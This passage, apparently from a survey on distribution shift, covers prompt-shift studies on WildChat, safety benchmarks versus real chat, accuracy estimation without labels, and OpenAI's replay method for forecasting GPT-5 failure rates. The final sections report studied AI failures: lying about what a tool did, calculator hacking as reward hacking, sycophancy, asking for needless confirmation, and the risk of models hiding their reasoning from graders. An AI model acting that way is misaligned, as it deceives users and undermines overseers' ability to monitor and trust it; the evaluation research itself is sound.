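These comparisons used images and tables. *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (Seegmiller and Preum, 2026) uses a framework called LENS to study real prompts. The prompts came from WildChat, a collection of a million conversations with OpenAI's models between April 2023 and May 2024. WildChat is also a source for the section "Replaying real conversations before a chat model is released".

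Seegmiller and Preum built 192 settings from the English prompts. In each, they trained a model on one set of prompts and answers, then gave it prompts from a later period, a different group of users or a different place. They grouped users by how early they had joined and how many prompts they sent per day. The nine places included California, Paris and Tokyo. They trained three base models on each of 27 training sets, producing 81 models.

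For comparison, they also trained a matching model for each setting. Its training data came from the same group or place as the evaluation prompts, or included all data up to and including the prompts' period. Both models answered the same 100 prompts, and GPT-4o picked the better answer or declared a tie.

| What differed | Settings | MAUVE | Lost | Won | Tied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 64 | 0.54 | 44% | 37% | 16% |
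| User group | 56 | 0.61 | 87% | 2% | 9% |
| Place | 72 | 0.05 | 88% | 1% | 9% |

Random samples of WildChat had an average MAUVE of 0.96, so all three kinds of shift were far larger than chance would produce. Perplexity, a measure of how poorly a language model predicts a text, hardly distinguished most of the shifts from random samples.

Across all settings, the mismatched models lost an average of 73% of the comparisons. This figure doesn't measure how much their accuracy fell. A model whose answers were always slightly worse would lose every comparison, though its users might barely notice. When the mismatch was in time, the models lost only slightly more often than they won, so older training data was a small disadvantage.

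MAUVE poorly predicted which kind of shift hurt performance most. Prompts differed slightly less between user groups than between periods, but the other model lost to the matching model twice as often in the user-group settings. This may be partly because the two models had more similar training in the time settings, where the matching model learned from all the months up to the evaluation month, including those the other model had learned from. In the user-group settings, the two models learned from entirely different people.

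MAUVE was more informative within a single kind of shift. Losses tended to increase with the number of months between training and evaluation, as the prompts became less alike. Prompts from Tokyo and California were unusually similar for two places, with a MAUVE of 0.54. The model trained on Tokyo's prompts lost 77% of its comparisons on California's, below the 88% average for places.

The differences between places may not be entirely due to geography. Both published examples from Pennsylvania are requests for a script about college sports, which suggests that a few heavy users could account for much of a region's data. One example from Paris is in French, although the study was meant to cover only English.

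The models were also small, with 7 to 14 billion parameters, and each learned from at most 10,000 prompts, so the results are most relevant to an operator that trains a small model for its own customers. A large general-purpose model has learned from far more varied text and would probably lose less. Seegmiller and Preum acknowledge that automated judges have limitations, and here an OpenAI model was judging imitations of OpenAI's answers. The random baseline covers only the shift measures, so it doesn't show how often a model loses to another trained on a random sample of the same prompts.

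### Safety benchmarks and ordinary chat

AdvBench and HarmBench are public collections of harmful requests, which developers use to check that a model refuses them. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) compared them with 9,089 real queries from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a large collection of conversations with chat models. Kaur measured similarity both with embeddings and with word counts that give more weight to rare words.

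Measured by word counts, the average similarity was 0.18 among the benchmark prompts and 0.057 between benchmark prompts and real queries. Measured by embeddings, the averages were almost the same, at 0.19 and 0.055.

Those two figures alone would not always establish a shift, because real queries are so varied that they may not resemble one another much either. The MMD formula also adds the average similarity among the real queries. That figure is missing here, but it can't be negative because the similarities are based on word counts, so the result is at least 0.18 − 2 × 0.057 = 0.066. Kaur's own MMD calculation also found a clear separation.

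The two benchmarks differed from each other about as much as each did from the real queries. A developer whose model does well on both therefore can't treat those results as evidence of how it will do in ordinary use.

Kaur cautions that a safety benchmark could differ greatly from everyday chat and still be close to what real attackers type, which is what its designers intend. Checking this would require a large collection of real attacks, and Kaur knows of no public one. A benchmark that resembled everyday chat would contain very few dangerous requests, so a large difference from everyday chat is no reason to discard a safety benchmark.

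The difference between users' prompts and test prompts limits what developers can conclude from a good test result. If a model gives no harmful answers to AdvBench's 520 prompts, the 95% upper bound on its rate of harmful answers to similar prompts is about 0.6%. As Kaur points out, this sets no limit on the rate in deployment without some further reason to link the two rates. GPT-4o's safety tests similarly missed its sycophancy in ordinary conversations.

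### Whether a detected difference does any harm

With enough data, a statistical test will detect differences that don't matter. In an example from du Pisanie and colleagues, a bank compares two samples of 100,000 customers, and the share of men has risen from 50% to 50.5%. A Kolmogorov-Smirnov test gives a p-value of 0.15%, low enough to raise an alarm at any usual threshold. The PSI is only 0.0001, because it measures how large the change is, not how certain the bank can be that it occurred.

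Even a large difference can be harmless. Rabanser and colleagues trained a classifier on photographs of objects from one side and evaluated it on photographs from the other. Their tests detected the change, but the classifier was just as accurate. They also found a harmless difference between the official training and test images of MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. The sixes leaned slightly to the right in one set but not in the other.

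*When to Trust a PFN* (2026) counts a shift as harmful only if accuracy falls by more than sampling error would explain, which is 4.8 percentage points with 1,280 items. The inputs in Adult Income, a standard data set for predicting people's incomes, changed substantially, but the shift counted as harmless because accuracy rose. *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (2024) and *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) likewise look for an increase in errors, not for any change in the inputs. To judge whether a detected shift is harmful, an operator has to estimate its effect on accuracy (see "Estimating accuracy on an operator's data without labels").

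A small difference can also do a lot of harm. Suppose the only change at the pharmacy is that questions about taking medicines together rise from 1% to 3% of prompts. The PSI is 0.02, far below the threshold. The best possible classifier would be right 51% of the time, and a test on 1,000 held-out prompts would detect the difference only about one time in six. But if the assistant gets 40% of these questions wrong and 2% of all others, its dangerous errors triple, from 4 to 12 per 1,000 prompts. Its overall error rate rises only from 2.4% to 3.1%.

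The pharmacy could easily have detected this by tracking that topic separately. An increase from 10 to 30 questions in samples of 1,000 would happen by chance only about 0.2% of the time. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (2026) describes checking subgroups this way to find failures that don't show up in an overall figure. Someone has to decide beforehand which topics are the ones where mistakes would be serious.

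Comparing prompts cannot detect a concept shift that leaves the prompts unchanged. For example, if a regulator starts requiring a prescription for a painkiller, customers may keep asking for it in the same words.

Pullu and colleagues demonstrated this with 20 artificial data streams in which the inputs stayed the same while the correct answers changed. Single-feature checks, including the PSI, detected nothing in four of the five families of streams, and they succeeded in the fifth because of a quirk in how the data was generated. MMD detected the change in every stream, but only because the researchers had given it the correct answers along with the inputs. The pharmacy's data doesn't include correct answers, so the pharmacy needs to follow changes in the rules and have someone check a few answers regularly.

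### Responding to an alarm

An alarm should first prompt a check for technical causes, such as the time stamps in the pharmacy's log. In the Toronto kidney trial, one such cause, a change of image format, made the model useless. Comparing old and new files could have revealed the change before anyone knew the patients' outcomes.

If the difference is real, the most useful next step is to read and label the inputs that differ most. Rabanser and colleagues found these inputs with the classifier that tells the two collections apart, choosing the ones it most confidently assigned to the new data. They then obtained correct labels and measured the original model's accuracy on these inputs. If the accuracy was poor, they treated the shift as harmful. They needed labels for only 0.1% to 1% of the full sample.

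For the pharmacy, a classifier that had learned the topic shares exactly would rank the questions about taking medicines together first. Their share of users' prompts is three times their share of test prompts, so each has a 75% chance of coming from a user. The figure is 63% for prescriptions, 50% for products and 41% for orders. Taking medicines together is the most dangerous topic, although it contributed only 0.02 to the PSI. The two samples together contain only 40 questions on it, and a real classifier would train on about half of those, which may be too few. The pharmacy could train the classifier on more of the month's prompts.

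Suppose a pharmacist checks the assistant's answers to 50 of the highest-ranked questions from the month's log and finds 20 wrong. The error rate of 40%, with a confidence interval of 28% to 54%, is high enough that the developer should send these questions to a person until it has improved the assistant. The developer should also add such questions to its test set, which had only ten.

The pharmacist deliberately checked unusual prompts, so the 40% is not the assistant's overall error rate. Getting 50 correct answers would not prove that the assistant was working well either, since the errors might be on prompts that look familiar, as they would be after a concept shift. Labelling a small random sample at the same time would help with both problems.

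Some operators can't let staff read what users typed. *Privacy-Preserving Data Drift Detection and Recovery for Large-Scale LLM Applications* (2026) describes a system, for a product with hundreds of millions of users, that monitors structured descriptions of queries instead of their text. The system can also generate artificial queries that match those descriptions, and a language model could not reliably tell them from real ones. Staff could read and label the artificial queries, but these may lack whatever is making the assistant fail, as with the insurer's recreated bills.

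## Estimating accuracy on an operator's data without labels

An operator that finds a difference between its data and the developer's test set still doesn't know how many errors the system will make. It could estimate the error rate by labelling a random sample, but labels can be expensive or slow to arrive. Researchers have therefore tried to estimate the rate from what an operator already has: the developer's labelled test results, its own unlabelled inputs, and the system's output on those inputs.

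### Reweighting the developer's results

Importance weighting counts a test item more heavily if inputs like it are more common in deployment than in the test. If an input x has frequency q(x) in the test and p(x) in deployment, its weight is w(x) = p(x)/q(x). With L_i equal to 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, the estimate from n test items is

error rate ≈ (1/n) Σ w(x_i) L_i

In the invoice example, digital files make up 80% of the test but 47% of the operator's invoices of the tested types, so each digital file in the test gets a weight of 0.59 and each scan gets a weight of 2.65. The weighted estimate is again 5.2%, half the true rate of 10.4%, because weighting cannot account for handwritten and combined invoices, which the test lacks.

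An operator without a list of types can get weights from a classifier that tells the two collections apart. If the collections are the same size and the classifier gives a prompt a 75% chance of coming from a user, the prompt's weight is 75/25, or 3, as with the pharmacy's questions about taking medicines together. Unequal weights also make the estimate less precise. An estimate from the 2,000 reweighted invoices is about as precise as one from 1,190 equally weighted invoices.

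The method requires that every kind of deployment input occur in the test and that the correct answer for each input stay the same. The second condition is harder to meet for text, because the weights come from an embedding or another numerical summary. Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael (2026) point out in *Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift* that a shift may involve details missing from the summary, or facts outside the text, such as who wrote it. The estimate can then be too optimistic. They add a margin for the worst case, but its size depends on how much the missing information matters, which the operator has to judge by comparison with the information it has.

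### Patients without a recorded outcome

Importance weighting also assumes that the labelled items are typical of the developer's data. Hospitals often know an outcome only for patients whose doctors ordered a test, and doctors don't choose those patients at random. Ulichney and Coston (2026), in *Beyond the Training Distribution*, correct for both this selection and a change in the mix of patients. They multiply each tested patient's importance weight by 1/π, where π is the chance that a similar patient gets tested. If such patients are twice as common at the new hospital, and the old hospital tested a quarter of them, each tested patient counts 2 × 4 = 8 times. A separate model predicts the size of the error for each kind of patient, which makes the result less sensitive to mistakes in the weights.

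Ulichney and Coston tried this on eICU, a database of more than 200,000 admissions to American intensive care units. They trained a model at one hospital and estimated its error at three others, where patients differed in age, race or ethnicity. In one experiment, they used real patient data but simulated the outcomes and the decisions about whether to test patients, so they knew the true error. They made older patients more likely to have the outcome and less likely to have their outcome recorded.

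The combined method had the least bias at all three hospitals. Correcting only for the mix of patients overstated the error at each one, and the overstatement grew as testing depended more on patients' characteristics. On overall accuracy, which also counts random variation, one of the simpler corrections did about as well as the combined method at two hospitals, and at the third the intervals were too wide to tell which method was best.

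In another experiment, Ulichney and Coston used real laboratory results. For low blood oxygen at one hospital, and for a blood marker called BNP at two, the error measured at the original hospital was much lower than the combined estimate. The correction can therefore change a hospital's decision, but the experiment doesn't show that the correction is right, because nobody knows the outcomes of the untested patients. In further simulations, every method became biased when the decision to test a patient depended on something missing from the records. This could happen in practice, since a doctor may order a test because of how ill a patient looks.

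### Changed customers or broken data

Reweighting can make an estimate worse if the inputs changed because of a fault in the operator's data. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a music service that predicts which subscribers will leave. If customers really listen less, more of them will leave. But if the software fails to match customers to their listening records, it may record zero listening for people who listen as much as before. The recorded data look similar in both cases.

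The table shows the error in three estimates of the model's F1 score, which ranges from 0 to 1. Optimal transport pairs each new record with an old one and reuses the old label. This method suits a fault that changes a customer's record but not the customer.

| What changed | Assuming no change | Importance weighting | Optimal transport |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers listened less | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
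| Matching failed for half of the records | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

Each method worked well for one cause and badly for the other. When both causes were present, the operator would have done better to assume that nothing had changed than to use either method.

Leest and colleagues instead copy the fault onto old data that already have labels. If the logs show that matching failed for half of the customers, their software blanks the same fields for a random half of the old customers and runs the model on the damaged records. It then reweights the results, using only features that the fault didn't affect. They tested this on twelve public data sets and three further cases, with six kinds of simulated fault. When data were missing in the subscriber case, the estimate of accuracy was off by an average of 13.5 percentage points if they assumed no change, 4.9 with ordinary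 weighting and 3.0 with the combined method. The combined method usually did best, but assuming no change was slightly better for the F1 score of a loan-default model with missing data.

These conditions were favourable because the researchers had introduced the faults themselves and, in most tests, the software had information about all of them. In a twelve-week illustration, the method missed a sharp fall in performance in week 8, when the share of subscribers leaving nearly doubled. The fall was already in the real data, and its cause is unknown. Labels took 37 days to arrive, so an operator relying on the estimate would have learned of the problem more than a month late.

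Knowing about a fault is still useful. The change of image format that disabled the Toronto kidney model was a fault of this kind, and reweighting by patients' ages would not have predicted it. Copying a fault also helps an operator decide what to repair. In week 6 of the illustration, matching failed for a large share of customers, but fixing it would have gained little.

### Confidence thresholds

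An operator can't use importance weighting to estimate accuracy on the handwritten invoices, but can use the invoice reader's confidence in its answers. Many systems attach a probability to each answer. The average of these probabilities is a simple estimate of accuracy, but usually a poor one after a shift, because the probabilities may no longer match how often the system is right.

Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, use a confidence threshold instead. The developer sets it so that the share of test items below it equals the test error rate. The invoice reader got 64 of the 2,000 test invoices wrong, so 64 must fall below the threshold, though not necessarily the same 64. The operator then runs the reader on its own invoices and counts how many fall below the threshold. If 900 of 10,000 do, the estimated error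 rate is 9%.

The method assumes that the share of items with confidence below the threshold still equals the share of errors after the shift. Errors above the threshold don't bias the estimate as long as there are equally many correct answers below it. On new versions of the ImageNet photograph dataset, the method's estimates were off by an average of 0.8 points, compared with 6.0 points for estimates based on average confidence.

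The estimates were much worse for unfamiliar kinds of object. Garg and colleagues used four collections in which a broad category could contain subtypes absent from the model's training data. The average errors were 4 to 10 points when the subtypes were familiar and 7 to 18 points when they were new. Handwritten invoices are such a new subtype, so the method is least reliable where importance weighting also fails. The document classifier DiT's confidence was likewise less informative on modern documents than on the tobacco files.

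Newer methods have improved some results but haven't solved the problem. *ALSA* (2025) introduces two of them. In its tests, the threshold method was off by 1.3 points on one replication of a standard image test and 4.6 on another, while one of the new methods was off by 2.8 and 0.6. An operator who has no labels can't tell which method's estimate is closer. *ODP-Bench* (2025) compares many methods for estimating accuracy without labels and reports that most were worse at ranking performance for a larger model than for a smaller one, although the threshold method was an exception.

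### Agreement between models

A developer can also train the same kind of system twice, with different random starting points, and count how often the two disagree on the operator's data. The disagreement rate equals the error rate if such systems are well calibrated as a group, meaning that an answer given by 70% of them is right 70% of the time. This assumption fails if the systems make the same mistakes. For example, two invoice readers trained on the same clean files may misread a handwritten 7 in the same way, and the disagreement rate would miss that error.

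In Garg and colleagues' experiments, this estimate was off by about 6 points on the new versions of ImageNet and 18 points on Amazon reviews. Average confidence was off by only 2.4 points on the reviews. An operator that buys a finished reader also can't train a second one without the developer's help.

For language models, *Operadic consistency* (2026) calculates a consistency score from a model's own answers. Using eleven models whose accuracy on a set of questions was known, the score predicted a twelfth model's accuracy on those questions to within 3 points on average. This requires someone to have already measured the eleven models on the same questions, and an operator that has the correct answers could measure the twelfth model's accuracy directly.

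### Learning to predict accuracy from measured shift

In *Learning to Evaluate*, Pham, Huynh and colleagues (2026) train a small network, MetaEvaluator, to predict a model's accuracy from how far its inputs have shifted from its training data. They generated 3.4 million questions paired with database queries and 2.5 million labelled images, at an estimated cost of $946, and drew 30,000 differently shifted subsets of 10,000 items each. For each subset and each model in a reference pool, they recorded three measures of distance from the model's training data and the model's true accuracy, and trained MetaEvaluator to predict the accuracy from the distances. To assess a new model, MetaEvaluator adjusts a short description of that model using labelled subsets, then predicts its accuracy on the operator's unlabelled data.

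| Average error of the estimate, in points | MetaEvaluator | Best alternative | Confidence threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turning questions into database queries | 3.7 | 9.6 | 17.7 |
| Classifying images | 3.8 | 9.7 | 17.5 |
| Large models seen only through their text output | 4.7 | 10.9 | 17.9 |

Once MetaEvaluator is ready, assessing a new model takes one or two minutes, compared with about three hours for methods that retrain. But its estimates are less accurate when its reference pool and generated data include little that resembles the models and shifts being tested. The average error rose from 3.1 to 7.5 points when the reference pool included fewer than a quarter of the tested architectures, and to 6.8 when the generated data covered few of the shifts. The threshold method also did far worse in these tests than in most of Garg's experiments, so a method's published error is a poor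 guide to its error on another task.

An accuracy estimate that is off by 4 points on average could be good enough to discard the worst of twenty candidates, but it would not have helped the insurer, which needed to know whether its reader's error rate was above or below 8%.

### When a developer's test ranks systems correctly

A buyer choosing between systems may not need an exact error rate, as long as the system that does best in the developer's test also does best on the buyer's data. The evidence that rankings carry over in this way is better than the large drops in accuracy might suggest. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour methods to modern neural networks, and tested each on familiar and shifted data. They plotted the two accuracies against each other on a probit scale, which stretches the ranges near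 0% and 100%.

The points often fell almost exactly on a straight line. R², which is 1 for a perfect line, was 0.996 for the ImageNet replication on which every model had lost so much accuracy, and 0.984 for satellite images from later years. Models stayed on the line regardless of their type or how much training data they had. In a simple mathematical version of the problem, Miller and colleagues proved that the transformed accuracies follow such a line closely. With a slope of 0.7, models scoring 95% and 97% on familiar data would both lose accuracy after the shift but keep their order, scoring about 87.5% and 90.6%.

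*Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) offers a way to estimate, without labels from the operator's data, the line that relates models' accuracy on the test set to their accuracy on that data. Where accuracy follows such a line, the rate at which pairs of models agree often follows nearly the same one, so the operator can estimate the line by measuring agreement.

Miller and colleagues also reported exceptions to their finding. They trained models to find tumours in tissue slides and tested them on slides from a new hospital. Models with 95% accuracy on familiar slides scored anywhere from 50%, which is chance, to 95% on the new ones. The slides differed mainly in how hospitals stained and photographed the tissue, much as a document reader's inputs differ from scanner to scanner.

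Later work found cases where the relation reverses. *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (Teney, Oh and colleagues, 2022) showed that better accuracy on familiar data can go with worse accuracy on shifted data. In such cases, a buyer who selects models by their accuracy on familiar data will miss the ones that do best on shifted data. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) traced such reversals to noisy data combined with irrelevant features that a model can use to fit the noise. *DeconDTN-Toolkit* (2026) studied data pooled from several sources, where the link between source and answer changes after training. It found that accuracy on the worst-served group in the familiar data didn't reliably predict worst-group accuracy after the change.

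The ranking of document parsers also changes with the type of page. The straight lines come from models of very different quality, whereas a buyer usually compares a few good ones. When two systems are a point apart, a small departure from the line can reverse their order, which is another reason to use such a ranking only to make a shortlist.

### Identical invoices with different correct answers

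None of these methods can detect an unrestricted change in the correct answers. Suppose two operators receive the same invoices, each stating an amount before tax and a total including tax.

| Operator | Invoice shows | Reader returns | Ledger needs | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | €100 plus €19 tax, total €119 | €119 | €119 | 0% |
| B | €100 plus €19 tax, total €119 | €119 | €100 | 100% |

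The pages, the reader's answers, its confidence and its agreement with any other reader are the same for both operators, so every label-free method must give both the same accuracy estimate. The true accuracy is 0% for one operator and 100% for the other. However many unlabeled invoices the method uses, an estimate of 50% is off by 50 points for both operators, and any other estimate is off by more for one of them.

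Garg and colleagues proved that, without restrictions on the system, an operator can determine its accuracy on new unlabeled data only if the operator's assumptions determine the distribution of correct answers for every input. They also constructed a case in which the same data are consistent with both covariate shift and label shift, which imply different error rates. The operator therefore needs other information to tell which kind of shift it faces, for instance by asking its accountants what a field in the data means.

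The same limit applies to systems that return a list of plausible answers. Han, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift*, study lists that must include the right answer at a set rate for every category, including rare ones. They show that even unlimited unlabelled data can't reveal how long the lists need to be, and calculate how many labelled examples are needed to find out. For ten categories, a 90% success rate in each and 95% confidence overall, their procedure needs at least 57 labelled examples per category. If a category has fewer, the procedure has to put it on every list. Halving the error in the cut-off for each list takes about four times as many labels.

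### Correcting an estimate with a few labels

An operator doesn't have to choose between a label-free estimate and a labelled sample. Prediction-powered inference, introduced by Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, uses a small labelled sample to measure how wrong the label-free estimate is, and corrects it:

estimate = (average prediction on unlabelled items) + (average of truth − prediction on labelled items)

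Suppose a checking program flags the invoices it predicts the reader got wrong. It flags 700 of the operator's 10,000 unlabelled invoices, so the estimated error rate without labels is 7%. Clerks then label another 500 invoices, drawn at random. The reader got 54 of the 500 wrong, but the program flagged only 36 of the 500. The program therefore underestimates the error rate by (54 − 36)/500, or 3.6 points, and the corrected estimate is 7.0% + 3.6% = 10.6%.

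The 500 labels alone would have given an estimate of 10.8%, with a 95% interval of 8.1% to 13.5%. If 32 of the 36 flagged invoices were real errors, the corrected interval is 8.6% to 12.6%. This interval is narrower because the program and the clerks agree on 474 of the 500 invoices, so the correction varies little between samples. Without the program, the operator would need about 890 labels for the same precision. If two clerks each spend four minutes on an invoice, as at the insurer, the program saves about 52 hours of work.

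A bad checking program doesn't bias the estimate. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) multiplies the predictions in both parts of the formula by a factor λ. At λ = 1 the predictions count in full, and at λ = 0 the estimate uses only the labels. The estimate is right on average for any fixed λ, and a well-chosen λ makes it at least as precise as the labels alone. Even if the program flagged none of operator B's invoices, the clerks would mark every total as wrong, and the correction would raise the estimate from 0% to 100%.

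*PRECISE* (2026), which applies the method to search rankings, states that the labelled and unlabelled items must come from the same source. The developer's test set therefore can't supply the labels, however large it is, and neither can a batch of invoices that a manager considers typical. If a new tax rule takes effect in July, labels from March won't correct July's estimate either.

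## Replaying real conversations before a chat model is released

An operator can use a few labels to correct an estimate only if the system has already run on the operator's data. Before a chat model is released, its developer has no real replies to label, but does have the conversations that people held with the previous model. In a method it calls deployment simulation, OpenAI now replays a sample of these with the new model and counts the failures in the new replies to forecast how often each kind of failure will occur after release. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026), Williams, Sheahan and colleagues tested the method on four models in the GPT-5 series, which OpenAI released between August 2025 and March 2026.

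### From a recorded conversation to a forecast

The procedure has five steps.

1. The researchers draw user messages at random from recent conversations with the old model. They keep each conversation up to and including the chosen message, and delete the old model's reply and everything after it.
2. The candidate model, the one awaiting release, writes a new reply. It runs in an environment as close as possible to the live service, with tools such as web search.
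3. An automated auditor searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet.
4. The researchers add any new kinds to their list and write grading instructions for each. A grader, which is another language model, applies the instructions to the new replies. The share of replies that it marks as failures is the forecast, which the researchers then freeze.
5. After the release, they run the same grader on real conversations with the new model and compare the result with the forecast.

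Because the sample is random, a type of request that makes up 1% of use makes up about 1% of the replays, as in a test based on one of Musa's operational profiles.

Each replay stops after one reply, so it can't show how users would respond to the new model. Williams and colleagues tried simulating several turns in preliminary experiments and found no meaningful improvement in the forecasts.

They tracked 20 kinds of failure, from hateful content to false claims of having finished a task, using GPT-5 as the grader. The list does not include sycophancy, the fault in the GPT-4o update, as a separate category. If the grader misses a failure both before and after release, the forecast will look accurate even though the predicted and measured rates are both too low. The grader also has to read the model's written reasoning to recognise some kinds of dishonesty, and this method would stop working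 if future models learned to hide their intentions.

### Whose conversations the sample leaves out

The study used about 1.3 million conversations, roughly 700,000 with GPT-5.4 and 200,000 with each of three earlier models. All came from ChatGPT users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, and software removed identifying details first. Williams and colleagues excluded temporary chats, OpenAI employees, ChatGPT Enterprise, the coding agent Codex, and the API, through which other companies build OpenAI's models into their products. They also excluded conversations with file attachments, because their software couldn't yet process those.

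The sample therefore leaves out many operators' uses. If the insurer sent its customers' bills to an OpenAI model through the API, the sample would exclude them for two reasons, the use of the API and the attachments. It would also exclude the pharmacy chain's assistant if that assistant used the API. OpenAI's forecasts could be accurate for ChatGPT and still be of little use to either company.

Either company could replay its own records instead. Before switching to a new model, the pharmacy could draw a few thousand recent conversations, have the new model answer the last question in each, and ask a pharmacist to check a random sample of the answers. The pharmacy would need its customers' permission or another legal basis to use the records this way.

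### Forecasts and results for GPT-5.4

Williams and colleagues compared the replays with two alternatives. The first was Challenging Prompts, an existing OpenAI test set of real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. The second was to assume that the new model would fail as often as the old one.

Failure rates changed at least 1.5-fold from one model to the next in 13 cases, counting only the kinds of failure that both the replays and Challenging Prompts cover. The replays correctly predicted the direction of 12 of these changes (92%), and Challenging Prompts 7 (54%). Across all 20 kinds of failure, the replays correctly predicted the direction of 84% of such changes.

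The replays' lead over Challenging Prompts is less solid than the percentages suggest. The two methods disagreed on five of the 13 larger changes, and the replays were right every time, but three of the five concerned extremist content. Challenging Prompts had found no extremist replies from any model, so it predicted no change. The replays found hardly any either, and their estimates for successive models differed by 0.5 or 0.6 per 100,000, which is about one reply in a sample of 200,000. A developer also can't know before release which rates will change 1.5-fold, and on the 14 smaller changes the replays were right eight times and Challenging Prompts nine.

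Forecasting a rate is harder than forecasting whether it will rise or fall. According to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the median error was 1.5-fold, so a typical forecast for a true rate of 10 in 100,000 would be about 15 or 6.7. The worst errors were roughly ten times larger. The table shows some of the best and worst forecasts for GPT-5.4, as failures per 100,000 replies.

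| Kind of failure | GPT-5.2 in real use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in real use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about what a tool did | 65 | 198 | 207 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45 | 23 | 18 |
| Hateful content | 18 | 25 | 39 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 13 | 11 | 32 |
| Stating made-up facts | 268 | 127 | 322 |
| Calculator hacking | 11 | 1.7 | 35 |

The replays forecast the rate of lying about tools very accurately, while assuming no change from the old model would have missed a threefold rise. But for made-up facts, the old model's rate was a much better predictor than the replays. Overall, the replays were closer than the assumption of no change for 11 of the 20 kinds of failure, but their average score was slightly worse because the scoring rule heavily penalises large misses on common failures. The gain on lying about tools and the loss on made-up facts almost exactly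 cancelled out, and calculator hacking accounted for most of the remaining deficit.

When a rate changed at least 1.5-fold, the replay estimate was closer to the true rate than the old rate was in 8 of 11 cases, compared with 3 of 9 when the rate changed less. Williams and colleagues attribute this to a fixed bias in the replays, which matters most when the true rate has barely changed. Assuming that rates will stay the same works well when they change little, but developers can't use that assumption to predict that a failure will become more common.

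Some of these forecasts were also made after the release. Williams and colleagues registered a first set on 6 March 2026, before OpenAI released GPT-5.4. They then made the replays more realistic and registered a new set on 20 April, a day before anyone on the team looked at the results. The March forecasts did not beat either alternative by a statistically significant margin. The April forecasts beat Challenging Prompts, but the researchers don't treat even that finding as confirmed, because they corrected errors in both comparisons after seeing the results. One error was a copying mistake that put GPT-5.2's rate of made-up facts at 74 instead of 268, which made the replays look more accurate than they were.

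### Calculator hacking

Calculator hacking appeared with GPT-5.1, which would use its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. This is a form of reward hacking, in which a model learns a trick that earns a high score in training without doing what its developers wanted. Calculator hacking was the most common misaligned behaviour that OpenAI measured in GPT-5.1.

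After that release, Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.1 write new replies in conversations recorded with the previous model, then ran their automated auditor on those replies. The auditor would have found calculator hacking before release. This is an advantage over a fixed test suite, because nobody had thought to test for the trick. The recorded conversations didn't need to contain it, since the new model produced it in response to ordinary requests.

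Finding calculator hacking is also the only such success so far, because it was the only significant new kind of misbehaviour that OpenAI knew of in ChatGPT over that period. For GPT-5.4, the auditor found nothing new in about 700,000 real conversations. If the auditor never misses a kind of misbehaviour that occurs at least ten times in the sample, then any new kind probably affects fewer than 1 in 35,000 replies. The only evidence for that assumption is that the auditor found calculator hacking, which was fairly common, in hindsight.

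The researchers could track calculator hacking once they had found it, but their forecast for GPT-5.4 was too low by a factor of 21. They acknowledge that errors this large limit how far anyone can currently rely on the method.

### Different conversations or an unfaithful replay

A forecast can be wrong because people talk to the new model about different things. It can also be wrong because the replay environment differs from the live service, so that the same model behaves differently in the same conversation. To separate the two, Williams and colleagues replayed GPT-5.4 twice, once on GPT-5.2's conversations and once on its own. The error in the forecast is then the product of two ratios:

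forecast / actual rate = (replay on old conversations / replay on new conversations) × (replay on new conversations / actual rate)

Both ratios compare a model with itself, but the first changes only the conversations and the second changes only the environment. Suppose GPT-5.4 fails 15 times per 100,000 in replays of old conversations, 10 times in replays of its own conversations, and 40 times in real use. The ratios are 15/10, or 1.5, and 10/40, or 0.25, and their product is 0.375. The replay environment alone would make the forecast too low by a factor of 4, but the old conversations raise it by a factor of 1.5, so the forecast is too low by a factor of about 2.7.

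The environment caused most of the largest errors in the GPT-5.4 forecasts. With a perfectly faithful environment, the worst error would have been about 2.5-fold instead of 21-fold. Williams and colleagues suspect the main reason was that they generated the replies with different software from the live service, a problem they have since fixed. Tools are a harder problem because a web search in April doesn't return what it returned in January, and a trick like calculator hacking could easily depend on how the browser tool responds.

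OpenAI considers this good news, because engineers can improve a replay environment more easily than they can predict what users will ask. A developer can also check the environment before a release by replaying the deployed model's own conversations with that same model and comparing the failure rate with its failure rate in real use. Any difference beyond chance comes from the environment.

The small effect of the conversations needs more caution. GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 are similar products that the same people used a few months apart, and Williams and colleagues warn that the result may not hold for a model with markedly new abilities. Failure rates also varied from week to week while a single model was in use. For a typical kind of failure, this variation was larger than the change from that model to the next. OpenAI changed its models' standing instructions during those periods, so users'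 behaviour may not explain all of the variation. Still, the finding suggests sampling conversations from the latest few weeks, whereas the researchers had sampled from several months.

### WildChat as a public substitute

Outside researchers can't use OpenAI's private conversations, but they can download WildChat, a collection of ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. Its users got free access to the models in return for agreeing to publication. Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 of these conversations with each of three GPT-5 models. The failure rates they estimated this way differed from the real rates by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for replays of recent private conversations.

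WildChat's predictions are surprisingly good for conversations two or three years old. When the researchers used it to predict which of two models would fail less often, they were right 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026), a companion study with more models, found that GPT-5.1 also used its calculator trick on WildChat prompts, at about the rate seen in real use. To cover 95% of the forecasts, Sheahan and Carroll had to allow for errors of up to 11-fold in either direction.

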